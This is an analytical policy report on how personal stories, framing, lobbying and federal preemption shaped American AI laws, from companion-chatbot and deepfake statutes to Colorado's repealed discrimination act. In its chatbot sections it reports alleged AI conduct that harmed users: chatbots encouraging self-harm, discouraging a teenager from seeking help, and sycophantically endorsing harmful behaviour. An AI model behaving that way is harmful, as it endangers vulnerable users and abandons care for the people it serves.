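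In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation for why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. In quiet times, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists runs a policy area that outsiders find technical and dull. The circle's power depends on what they call the policy image, the way people understand and discuss the subject. When the image changes, outsiders take an interest, other politicians and agencies demand a say, and the circle loses control. American nuclear power had the image of cheap, modern energy in the 1950s, but once critics had made people see it as a danger, its promoters could no longer settle policy among themselves. Framing matters more in this theory than in the study of disasters, because an image can change without a disaster. The theory also implies that discussing algorithmic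 discrimination only as a matter of error rates may help keep it under specialists' control.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm spreads through an "availability cascade", a chain reaction in which each person who voices a fear makes it seem more plausible to the next, partly through the availability heuristic. People who know little about a danger reasonably treat others' concern as evidence of it, and people who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, officials or companies that try to start a cascade to advance their own agenda. Businesses, for example, publicize huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns can draw attention to a neglected problem or spread a false belief.

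### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is an environmental scare. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. The site became a school and a playground, with houses around it. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and the local press began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but in early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged the water safe to drink.

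That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and took a petition door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and urged her neighbors to report every symptom to doctors and officials. Her group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Some scientists soon said the danger was exaggerated, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of helping a cover-up. By 1980, 80 percent of Americans polled wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the law known as Superfund that year, with $1.6 billion for cleanup over five years.

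Kuran and Sunstein regard the Love Canal episode as a mistake. State health researchers later found no abnormal trends among the residents, and nobody had proved that the site put anyone at significant risk. Public fear persisted after the studies. Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems in 1987, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning them up. But Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal as an example of a costly error, so it is weak evidence of how often cascades go wrong. Even if they are right about this dump, others may have been dangerous.

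The EPA had started drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, so the publicity can't have been the source of the idea. Kuran and Sunstein believe the publicity was crucial to the law's passage, and the timing makes that plausible. If AI laws follow the same pattern, vivid accounts will influence which existing proposals pass more than what those proposals contain.

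### Emails to 7,300 offices

A case like Love Canal can't show how lawmakers would have behaved without the story, because there is no comparison group that never heard it. An experiment can provide one, and Schiff and Schiff ran one by sending stories about AI to state legislators. Working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting each to a webinar.

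They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some told a story, such as Williams's arrest or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest gave only background on the think tank. Each version emphasized either ethics or technological competition.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with emails that gave only background, emails with stories raised engagement (clicks and webinar participation) by 34 percent and emails with expert information raised it by 28 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective because the difference is small. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one in both parties.

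The percentages are relative to the response rate for the background emails, so they may represent only a few extra offices. Suppose 5 of every 100 offices responded to the background email. A 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7, and a 28 percent increase to 6.4. A story would therefore draw responses from one or two more offices per hundred than the background email, and less than one more than a fact sheet. That would still be worthwhile for a campaigner with thousands of addresses, since the emails cost almost nothing.

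The background emails contained little about AI, so some of the gain may have come from giving people something about AI to click. Not all the stories were vivid accounts of harm either, because competition with China has no identified victim. The experiment therefore shows that legislators will look at stories as readily as at technical information, which surprised the researchers, but it doesn't show that a vivid account of an AI harm attracts more attention than a diffuse one.

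Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, though the others may need the information most. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage, so sending stories before a state settles on its approach may be a better use of effort than sending better stories later.

### Whose story is it?

Researchers at Penn State ran five similar trials on a different subject, addiction. They sent federal and state policymakers fact sheets about substance use, with or without a personal story (Long and colleagues, 2024, *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement*). Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*).

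| Trial | Story in the email | Result compared with no story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender's own experience of substance use | More clicks on the fact sheet (p = 0.049) |
| 2 | The sender's reasons for studying it | More clicks (p = 0.012) |
| 3 and 4 | Someone else's experience | Fewer opens, replies and clicks (each p < 0.001) |
| 5 | Lived experience, sent by its author or by a researcher | More replies from either sender; more opens when the author sent it |

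Long suggests that policymakers may find someone else's story inauthentic. That is plausible but can't fully explain the result, because people decide whether to open an email before they read the story in it. The sender's name, the subject line or a preview must have put some of them off. In the fifth trial, researchers who passed on another person's story did get more replies, so secondhand stories don't always put policymakers off. The first result is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

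Two differences in design may explain why the trials seem to contradict Schiff and Schiff, whose emails told Williams's story on behalf of a think tank and did well. The Penn State team wrote to policymakers it had already identified as "legislative champions" on substance use, who may have had less need of a story. Its control emails also contained a useful fact sheet, which is a tougher comparison than a description of an organization. A parent who writes to a legislator about a child's death is like the senders in the first trial, while an advocacy group that retells the case is closer to those in the third. The parent's advantage is hard to reproduce for biased screening, because few rejected applicants know they have a story to tell.

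Personal stories can also fail to influence policymakers. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes an effort to get policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories to attend a briefing on how policies affect men and women differently. Invitations with personal stories didn't bring more replies or pledge signatures than plain ones, and people who got a plain invitation were more likely to attend. Severe flooding during the study kept some elected officials away, so the stories may not have caused the lower attendance. The researchers also point out that, unlike them, few earlier teams had registered their hypotheses in advance, so the published studies may be mostly successes.

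### From clicks to votes

A legislator may click on a story and still vote against the bill it supports. Few experiments measure legislators' positions on bills, and the clearest one tested information instead of stories. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, researchers randomly gave state legislators policy research about pending proposals. Cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a bill, rose 60 percent above its usual rate. When the research was critical of a bill, fewer legislators cosponsored it and fewer voted for it.

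Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) came closer to comparing vivid and diffuse accounts. In a web experiment, 496 state legislators read about food deserts, which are areas without shops that sell healthy food. The text told the story of either an individual or a whole community, and some legislators also saw a map of food deserts across the country. The map seemed to affect their responses only when it came with the story of an individual, so the effect of a statistic may depend on the story beside it. The experiment measured stated support for policies, not actual votes.

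Outside experiments, the evidence is mostly case studies. *Using narratives to impact health policy-making*, a review of research on stories in health policy, includes the campaign of Clare Oliver, a young Australian who spoke out against tanning beds before she died of melanoma in 2007. Every Australian state and territory later banned people under 18 from using them. Researchers who studied the news coverage concluded that her story was influential. It probably was, but coverage alone can't show how many of the bans would have passed without her.

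### Where sponsors put a bill

Much of what decides a bill's fate happens after it has a lawmaker's attention. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American states handled AI between 2019 and 2022 and argue that sponsors go "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of people, habits and arguments around an established area such as policing, insurance or education. Because AI touches many of these areas, a sponsor can attach a bill to one where the parties agree more easily.

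The researchers surveyed 129 legislators or their offices in 44 states. Only about 2 percent of those invited took part, so the answers probably come from people with an unusual interest in AI. Large majorities in both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but the parties disagreed about remedies and particular uses. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Similarly, 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

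The researchers then traced four cases of laws that passed. In Idaho, Republican representative Greg Chaney sponsored a 2019 bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters at first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill would have required proof that it was not. After opponents disputed the bias, Chaney and his allies talked instead about "black box" technology and secrecy. The legislature dropped the proof requirement, kept the public's right to inspect the software's documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

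The bail bond industry also helped the Idaho bill. It stands to lose business when software leads judges to release more defendants without bail, and the head of its trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill and testified for it. The arguments about secrecy therefore don't fully explain the law.

In Illinois, opposition to regulating AI in hiring grew as the requirements became tougher. In 2019 the state required employers to tell applicants if AI would analyze their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill passed out of a House committee without debate or witnesses, and members of both parties voted for it. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment also passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it had no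 enforcement provisions.

In 2021, Colorado legislators voted along party lines to pass a bill on racial discrimination in insurers' use of data and algorithms. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The next year, the state restricted face recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the new one. Six academics supported the 2022 bill, and only two witnesses testified against it. Discrimination was one of several arguments for it, and because it covered schools as well as police, the debate was not only about crime.

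These cases suggest that a bill's frame matters less for its vividness than for the party loyalties it brings to mind. Secrecy is an undramatic harm, but both Republicans and Democrats could object to it. Race is easier to describe vividly, and it brought existing divisions into the debate. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't say how often a well-chosen frame failed to save a bill. They also see less room for agreement as AI companies organize their lobbying and the parties take clearer positions.

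### Does the public set the agenda?

Voters' alarm may reach lawmakers even when no campaigner emails them. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public posts about AI on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, week by week. In weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual, Congress posted 22 percent more about AI, or about 8.2 posts instead of 6.7. Congress had little influence on the public.

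The relationship was also clear for posts about innovation, where the increase was 20 percent. For posts about ethics it was 13 percent and could have been chance (p = 0.149), so Schiff concludes that the public played no special role in drawing Congress's attention to AI's ethical problems. That is fair, but the result doesn't rule out public influence. Members of Congress posted about ethics only about twice a week, which makes an effect hard to detect, and 13 percent is not very far from 20.

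The trend over the three years is stronger evidence. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must have been hearing about ethics from other people, such as researchers, advocates, journalists and their own staff. Schiff's earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), called the early American agenda "primarily expert-driven". The public's posts came from people who used the hashtag #AI, who are unlikely to be typical voters, and all the posts predate ChatGPT. Posting about an issue is also a much weaker commitment than voting on it.

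State lawmakers seem to respond to a different mix of people. A study of 122 million posts from 2018 and 2021, summarized in CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025), found that they followed the concerns of politically engaged partisans in their states and of members of Congress. State news outlets had a more moderate influence, and presidents and national outlets such as CNN had little. If the same holds for AI, a nationally reported death would influence state lawmakers mainly through constituents, state news outlets or Congress.

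### How to tell whether a story drove a law

Many things can lead to a law, so a vivid account that came before it is only a possible cause. Five tests help to judge whether the account made a difference.

An account can only have caused a decision that came after it, and the date a bill was drafted matters as much as the date it passed. Love Canal came too late to be the origin of Superfund, but it may be why Congress voted for the law. Timing is a weak test when several things happen together. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and again between May 9 and June 20, 2023, and found that support for regulating AI had risen significantly, most of all among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but so did more powerful models, and leading scientists published their warning of extinction during the second survey. The researchers acknowledge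 that they can't rule out other causes.

If a particular harm prompted a bill, the bill's rules should aim to prevent that harm. If the preamble mentions a dead teenager but the rules cover the labeling of AI images, something else probably prompted the bill. Changes to the text are especially useful evidence because they show which concerns survived bargaining. In Idaho, the requirement on bias was removed and the one on secrecy stayed.

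Lawmakers often explain in hearings why they introduced a bill. If a sponsor had never worked on AI before meeting a victim's family, that is good evidence that the family's story had an influence. But sponsors give the reasons they expect to persuade their colleagues. Chaney changed his main argument when the first one met resistance, so neither argument is a reliable guide to his motive.

Comparing a successful bill with similar bills that failed is the most demanding test of whether a story mattered, and researchers often skip it. If a story got a bill passed, similar bills without a story should have passed less often, and bills with an equally moving story should rarely have failed. Neither comparison is possible if researchers look only at bills that passed. Of the 191 state bills on AI in 2023, 177 had not become law. For the Australian tanning-bed bans, it would help to know whether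 places where Clare Oliver's story was unknown passed the same rule at about the same time.

A **rival explanation** is a cause other than framing that could account for a law's fate. The table lists the main ones for AI laws.

| Rival explanation | How it can decide a bill's fate | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to business | Companies fight expensive duties and ignore cheap ones | Who testified, and which duties the legislature removed |
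| Breadth | A rule for one kind of product makes few enemies, while a rule for all automated decisions makes many | How many industries the bill covers |
| Party ownership | Voters link some issues, such as racial justice, to one party, so the other party resists | How the parties voted on similar bills that had nothing to do with AI |
| Exemption from preemption | State laws on subjects that federal action leaves alone are safer to pass and likelier to survive | Which subjects federal measures exempt |
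| Existing legal models | Lawmakers can copy a rule that already works elsewhere, such as notice and consent | Whether the text follows an earlier law |

These explanations can be hard to separate from framing because a story may shape the kind of bill lawmakers write. A case about one child and one chatbot suggests a narrow rule for chatbots, which few companies will oppose, so comparing only bills of the same breadth would hide part of the story's influence. But Illinois passed its video-interview law in 2019 with no committee witnesses. Hiring software is a typical source of bureaucratic harm, and the bill was narrow, cheap and easy for both parties to accept. At least some of the success that people credit to vivid stories could therefore come from the kind of bill they accompany.

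## Did teenage deaths and sexual deepfakes drive the fastest American AI laws?

Two AI harms with named victims, many of them children, quickly led to American laws. One is suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot, and the other is the sexual deepfake, a fake nude or pornographic image that AI makes of a real person. If vivid accounts speed up legislation, these two cases should show it. But there are also strong rival explanations for the speed, because most of the bills were narrow, appealed to both parties and borrowed from older rules.

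### From a lawsuit to a statute

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented personalities. His death became public that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a judge rejected the company's defense that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and let the case continue as a product liability claim, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a California legislative staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The parties later settled.

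Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in late August. His father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the first international AI safety summit, then rose when the press reported on AI and suicide. Search indexes usually measure interest relative to its own peak, so they can't show how many people searched. Reuters had also reported that August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, so the Raine case may not explain the whole rise. Still, the search data are better evidence than a survey experiment would be that a vivid account can draw attention to regulation outside the laboratory.

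The first laws were already under way by then. California state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243, their bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. New York put a rule on companion chatbots in its state budget that May. Raine's case can't have prompted either law, though Bellan (2025) reported in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* that SB 243 "gained momentum" after his death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, nine months after its introduction. As with Love Canal and Superfund, the best-known story came too late to prompt the law but in time to help it pass, though Setzer's earlier case could have prompted it.

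### What the chatbot laws require

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The committee's staff think this can include general products such as ChatGPT. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.

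When an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Babwah Brennen (2026) writes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the New York and California laws became the model for most of those that followed. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Babwah Brennen directs, counted 109 state AI laws enacted in 2026 by July 1, not counting 28 laws on data centers. That was down from 121 in the same period of 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Companion chatbots were the most active area, with more than 100 bills introduced and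 14 enacted, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control.

Most of these laws require warnings that the chatbot isn't human and some response to self-harm and to sexual content involving minors. They differ on how far to go beyond that:

- Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to flag and respond to thoughts of self-harm.
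- Oregon lets individuals sue. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by a group that lobbies for startups, calls this the first chatbot law to do so, although California's already did.
- Georgia's law reaches chatbots embedded in other platforms.
- Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI for certain purposes, which by Engine's account include providing emotional support, and allows damages of $150,000.

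Republican-backed bills more often contain strict age verification and parental oversight.

Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions and NYU counted 109 laws, a passage rate of about 7 percent, compared with nearly 14 percent for chatbot bills. These rates are rough because the two groups may not count bills in the same way. They suggest that a chatbot bill was about twice as likely to pass as a typical AI bill, though most chatbot bills had not passed by July.

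### Do the tests point to the deaths?

The rules in these laws match the harms in the lawsuits fairly well. SB 243 deals with self-harm, sexual content for minors and users mistaking a chatbot for a person, all of which bear on Setzer's case. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help from his family. As it stood in June 2026, a second California bill, SB 1119, required operators to stop chatbots from discouraging children from telling a professional or a trusted adult about a safety concern.

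Lawmakers were also open about having the deaths in mind. They named SB 1119 "Adam's Law", and Senator Steve Padilla's announcement of its passage, *A Victory for Children*, includes a statement from Raine's parents. A photograph with the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine among legislators at the September 2026 ceremony, holding a picture of her son. The committee's staff described the deaths of Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, and printed part of Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT. They also cited statistics, including a finding that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 percent do so daily.

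The name probably matters less than it seems, because the Senate had already passed the bill 39 to 0 in May, and on July 1 its official subject was still "Companion chatbots: children's safety".

It is much harder to tell whether similar bills failed before the deaths, because chatbots that could hold such conversations were too new for there to have been many such bills. But California had already imposed a duty to disclose in 2018, when it required bots to identify themselves if they try to sell something or influence a vote. No death prompted that law.

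Illinois bills from the same period allow a better comparison, but they don't show that a victim's story helps a bill pass. Three bills would have made businesses tell customers when they were dealing with an AI, which is also one of the duties in the chatbot laws. These bills were not linked to a particular victim, and all three failed, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). But Illinois's bill on companion chatbots, which included a crisis protocol, also failed.

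### One signature and one veto

California provides the most useful comparison, because in 2025 its legislature sent Governor Newsom two chatbot bills prompted by the same victims' cases. The stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children if it was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. ArcaMax reported that Raine's parents were among those who urged Newsom to back it. He signed the milder bill, SB 243, and vetoed AB 1064 hours later.

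| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and follow a protocol on self-harm | Keep chatbots capable of certain harms away from children | Assess risks before release, limit children's use by default, alert parents to self-harm |
| OpenAI's position | Praised the signing | Lobbied against it | Negotiated over it, then supported it |
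| Outcome | Signed October 2025 | Vetoed October 2025 | Signed September 2026 |

Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, from the child advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blames the industry. Both could be right, since companies had argued against the bill and its standard would have been hard to meet. Either way, the family's story was not enough to get the stricter bill past an objection that the milder one avoided.

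OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age checks, independent audits and limits on emotional manipulation. LAist reported that, according to critics, any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could have made the measure very hard to strengthen. In March a coalition of child safety and civil society groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, when at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators built SB 1119 on the measure's framework.

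Adam's Law passed the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It requires age checks, a risk assessment before a company releases a new companion chatbot, independent audits, and default limits on children's use that only a parent can change. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs such as romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm.

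Adam's Law is tougher than SB 243, and OpenAI endorsed it. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI favored a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but a year later its vice president Ann O'Leary was working with the bill's authors. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the talks, and Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. By then the lawsuits had changed the companies' products. Character.AI had banned minors, and OpenAI had begun letting parents link their accounts to their children's. A company that already has parental controls can more easily comply with a law requiring them, so the deaths may have weakened opposition to the law by leading to the lawsuits.

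Bargaining also seems to have brought the bill closer to Raine's case. The June version required operators to notify parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any "covered harm", which included financial loss, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. In the authors' summary of the final bill, the triggers for notification are a credible threat of imminent self-harm or knowledge that a child has harmed themselves.

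### The federal exemption and the social-media model

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also listed kinds of state law that the federal government should not preempt, including those on child safety and data centers. A legislator who wanted to regulate AI in 2026 therefore had a good reason to choose chatbots that talk to children. Babwah Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect.

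The order can't explain the California and New York laws, which came before it. An exemption also doesn't seem to be enough to multiply laws on a subject. The number of data center laws went from 27 in the first half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, although the newer ones were often stricter. Chatbot laws went from two in all of 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026.

Accounts of harm to children may also be part of the reason for the exemption. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws because it could have blocked state protections for children online, and the Senate dropped it. The White House may have exempted child safety to avoid the same fight, though nobody has shown that this was the motive. If it did, the exemption is one of the ways these accounts affected the law rather than a wholly separate cause.

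Legislators could model chatbot rules on social media rules. Adam's Law uses the age signal that a 2025 California law requires devices to send to apps, and its limits on notifications and targeted advertising also come from social media regulation. Weeks before the signing, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its child safety measures to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately made its products addictive, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Anyone proposing a chatbot bill could therefore draw on public anger at social media companies.

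A moving story can achieve little against determined opponents. Parents whose children died after online harm have campaigned for years for the federal Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms responsible for preventing harms to minors. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that such bills repeatedly passed the Senate and died in the House. These parents' accounts were as vivid as the Raines' and more numerous. But their bill threatened the main business of some of the country's largest companies, while limits on children's chatbot use cost OpenAI much less.

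### Deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

In October 2023 a classmate used an AI app to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and spread them on Snapchat. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey high school had made similar images of girls there. Both Berry and Mani became public advocates. In June 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and he often described how Berry's images stayed online for months until his office contacted Snapchat. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, eleven months after Cruz introduced it.

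The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement addresses exactly what went wrong for Berry, which is good evidence that her account shaped the text. The criminal penalties have a different explanation. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress could extend a familiar offense to fakes.

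The failure of a second deepfake bill shows that a famous victim isn't enough to get a law passed. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely in January 2024, and within days senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it unanimously that July, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended. Swift was far better known than Berry, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act had the backing of Melania Trump, who campaigned for it as first lady, and that probably helped in a Republican House. One comparison can't separate Trump's influence from the effect of the bills' different remedies.

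States have continued to legislate on sexual deepfakes, again across party lines. Washington passed a law on explicit fakes in 2026, and a California law makes companies liable if they keep providing services to deepfake pornography sites after receiving notice. But a New York bill that would have let victims of explicit deepfakes sue failed in the latest session. European lawmakers banned "nudifier" systems, the tools used to make such images.

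### Do the rules fit the harm?

Some critics accept that the deaths call for a response but think legislators chose the wrong one. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) grants that child suicides and violence show a "clear need" for effective regulation, but describes a "legislative reflex" to protect children from every new technology. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies. Ambrose supports parental controls, a signal parents can use to mark a device as a child's, and rules for conversations about suicide. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans on targeted advertising, arguing that legislators copied these measures from social media laws that didn't work.

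By that standard, Adam's Law is mixed. Crisis referrals and alerts to parents respond directly to what the Raines allege, but the advertising limits are unrelated. ITIF is less convincing on time limits and in its view that legislators are scapegoating sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a cap on their length has some basis. On sycophancy, California's committee staff cited a 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers did.

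The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about privacy and free expression. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a federal bill by Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz that would give parents prescribed controls over teenagers' use of chatbots. Mullin argues that one mandate can't suit all teenagers and families. The EFF had raised a related complaint about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, warning that 48 hours is too short for platforms to check whether a request is genuine, so they may delete lawful images to be safe. This is a real drawback, although a long delay made the harm to Berry worse.

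The stories' influence is easiest to see in whom the California law leaves out. The committee's staff also described a 23-year-old Texan who died after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, and cited OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them must be adults. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to extend the bill to all users, but Adam's Law protects children, leaving adults with only the weaker protections in SB 243. There are reasonable arguments for this limit, since adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices and a law restricting their conversations would face a harder First Amendment challenge. But if legislators had started from the size of the harm, they might have given crisis protection for adults a higher priority.

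### The unfinished federal bills

On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety bills, by 267 to 117. It would require parental controls for AI chatbots, games and messaging. The first version would have overridden more state law, but a compromise would let states set stricter rules. Representative Frank Pallone described the act as "a floor, not the ceiling" in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). California could therefore keep its law, which is stricter than the federal standard in several respects.

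On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, including KOSA and a requirement that AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The two chambers still had to settle their main dispute, which was whether social media platforms should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, a duty that only the Senate version includes. Both versions include parental controls for chatbots, but those can't become law in these packages until the chambers settle the dispute.

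## Why did broad American laws against algorithmic discrimination fall away?

In the first half of 2026, 14 states enacted laws on companion chatbots, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination went through what Babwah Brennen calls a "near total collapse". Colorado, the first state to enact one, repealed it before it took effect. The law's cost and breadth, and the politics of the word "discrimination", probably explain more of what happened than the difficulty of picturing diffuse harms, although Colorado's history partly fits that explanation too.

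### Four weeks from bill to law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 came out of a working group and had no named victim behind it. In the summer of 2023, Connecticut state senator James Maroney gathered legislators from several states to write rules on AI because Congress had not, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced his version on April 10, 2024. The legislature passed it on May 8, the last day of its session, and Democratic Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. The process took about five weeks, compared with nine months for California's first chatbot law and eleven for the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. A bill about a diffuse harm can therefore move faster than bills with famous victims, at least when a short session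 forces a decision.

Colorado's act covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's schooling, job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers, which build such systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps a company had to take to be presumed to have used such care. A deployer had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment (a review of what a system does and whom it could harm) and check each system every year for discrimination.

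Hardly anyone who testified wanted the bill as it stood. At the Senate hearing in April, every witness except a group of students asked the committee to change the bill or reject it. For the House hearing in May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses: one supported the bill, four opposed it, one was neutral and eleven wanted amendments. Business groups thought the bill too strict. The state's main union federation opposed it as too weak, telling senators that it let the industry regulate itself.

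Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill was as good as he could hope for, given that it "basically has its origins in model legislation written ...". The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut but not in Colorado.

### Two years of retreat

Polis signed the act while urging legislators to improve it. Less than a month later, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself promised in an open letter to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024). They warned that a broad definition of AI and disclosure duties could impose "prohibitively high costs" on local businesses. They proposed defining AI more narrowly, focusing on developers instead of the small companies that use their software, and investigating after the fact instead of requiring advance disclosure. They did not mention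 dropping the duty of care.

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the regular session of 2025. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and five days of talks produced a tentative deal that collapsed overnight. The deal would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, even though developers don't deal with the public (Route Fifty, *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*, 2025). Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer advocates, unions and other businesses had come together but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The legislature only postponed the act's start, from February to June 30, 2026.

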